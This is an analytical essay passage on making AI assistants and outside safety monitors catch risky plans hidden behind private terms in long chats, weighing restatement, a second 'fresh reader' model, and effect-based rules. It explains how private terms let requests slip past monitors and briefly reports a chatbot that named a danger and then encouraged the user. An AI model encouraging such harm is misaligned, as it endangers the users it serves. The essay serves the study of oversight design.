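### Asking for plain words

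The assistant could restate an important request in plain words before acting on it. In reply to message 200, it might write, "You want to put the rest of the money borrowed against your house into this company tomorrow. Is that right?" The user can then correct any misunderstanding, and an outside safety check that reads the exchange has a clear description of the plan.

Restating what a private term means would address two problems: the assistant may miss the meaning, and an outside check may not have been told it. People in reference games check their understanding this way more often than language models do, but this evidence is indirect and does not show that restatement would make an assistant safer.

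Having the assistant restate the plan would not fix a failure to act on the danger, because an assistant can restate the plan perfectly and still write the checklist without a warning. In the Character.AI test, the chatbot mentioned the danger in its own words before encouraging the user.

Restating every request would soon be tiresome. If the assistant restated only requests to spend money, take medicine or do something irreversible, the man might see five restatements in 200 messages. But a private term can also keep the assistant from recognising these requests. The assistant also has to be careful with people in distress. A grieving woman who says she wants to "go home" may mean her parents' house, and an abrupt question about suicide could upset her. Gently asking what she means would do less harm if she did mean the house.

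The assistant could also send the restatement only to the outside check. This avoids interrupting the user, but it takes extra computation and the user can't correct mistakes in the restatement. This practice could also feel like surveillance if the company didn't explain it.

### Testing with a fresh reader

Another remedy is to test whether the request can be understood without the earlier messages. A second model would receive only the last few messages and write down what the user wanted. Software would compare that description with the assistant's restatement. If the two differed, for example if one described vegetables and the other a loan, the software would request the earlier messages.

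The disagreement between the two descriptions reveals the private term. Only asking the second model whether it understands message 200 would not be enough, because the message makes sense as a remark about gardening and the model could give a confident but completely wrong answer.

Overhearers and language models without shared context do misunderstand people's private names and codes, so there is some basis for testing whether a fresh reader misunderstands messages late in a conversation. The test is unproven as a safety alarm, and it would also flag many harmless messages, because people constantly write things like "use the second version" or "do what we did for Anna". If a fresh reader misunderstood 30% of late messages, the test would flag 300,000 in every million, compared with perhaps 500 that contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A misunderstood message could prompt a safety check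 to read more of the conversation, but it would be a poor reason to suspect the user.

The fresh reader itself sees very little, which protects the user's privacy at first, but each disagreement exposes more of the conversation. The test also requires two descriptions and a comparison for each message, though all three can be short.

### Writing rules about effects

A company can also change the rule that the assistant and the safety check apply. A rule against "encouraging high-risk investments" might lead a reviewer to look for shares, loans and promises of profit. A rule about effects, such as "Don't help someone carry out a plan that could make them lose their home unless they understand the risk," would cover the checklist whatever the plan is called.

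OpenAI's instruction to pay attention to indirect signals is a partial step in this direction. The company's October 2025 results improved at about the same time, but it had also changed the model's training, so nobody can tell how much the rule's wording contributed. Meta's reviewers left up posts with the monkey emoji that the rules already covered, which is a reason for caution.

A rule about effects requires no extra computation, but applying it to a private term requires the earlier messages, a summary or a glossary. Reviewers also have to predict what a reply will do. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases, even though they were specialists looking at complete examples. A strict reviewer would interrupt many people who had already thought carefully about the risk.

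Applying the rule can also require more personal information than any of the messages contain. Two men might each agree with the assistant on the same meaning and later send the same message 200. If one has a large pension and a second home, and the other would have nowhere to live, the rule requires different answers, which the assistant can give only if it knows a good deal about both men's lives.
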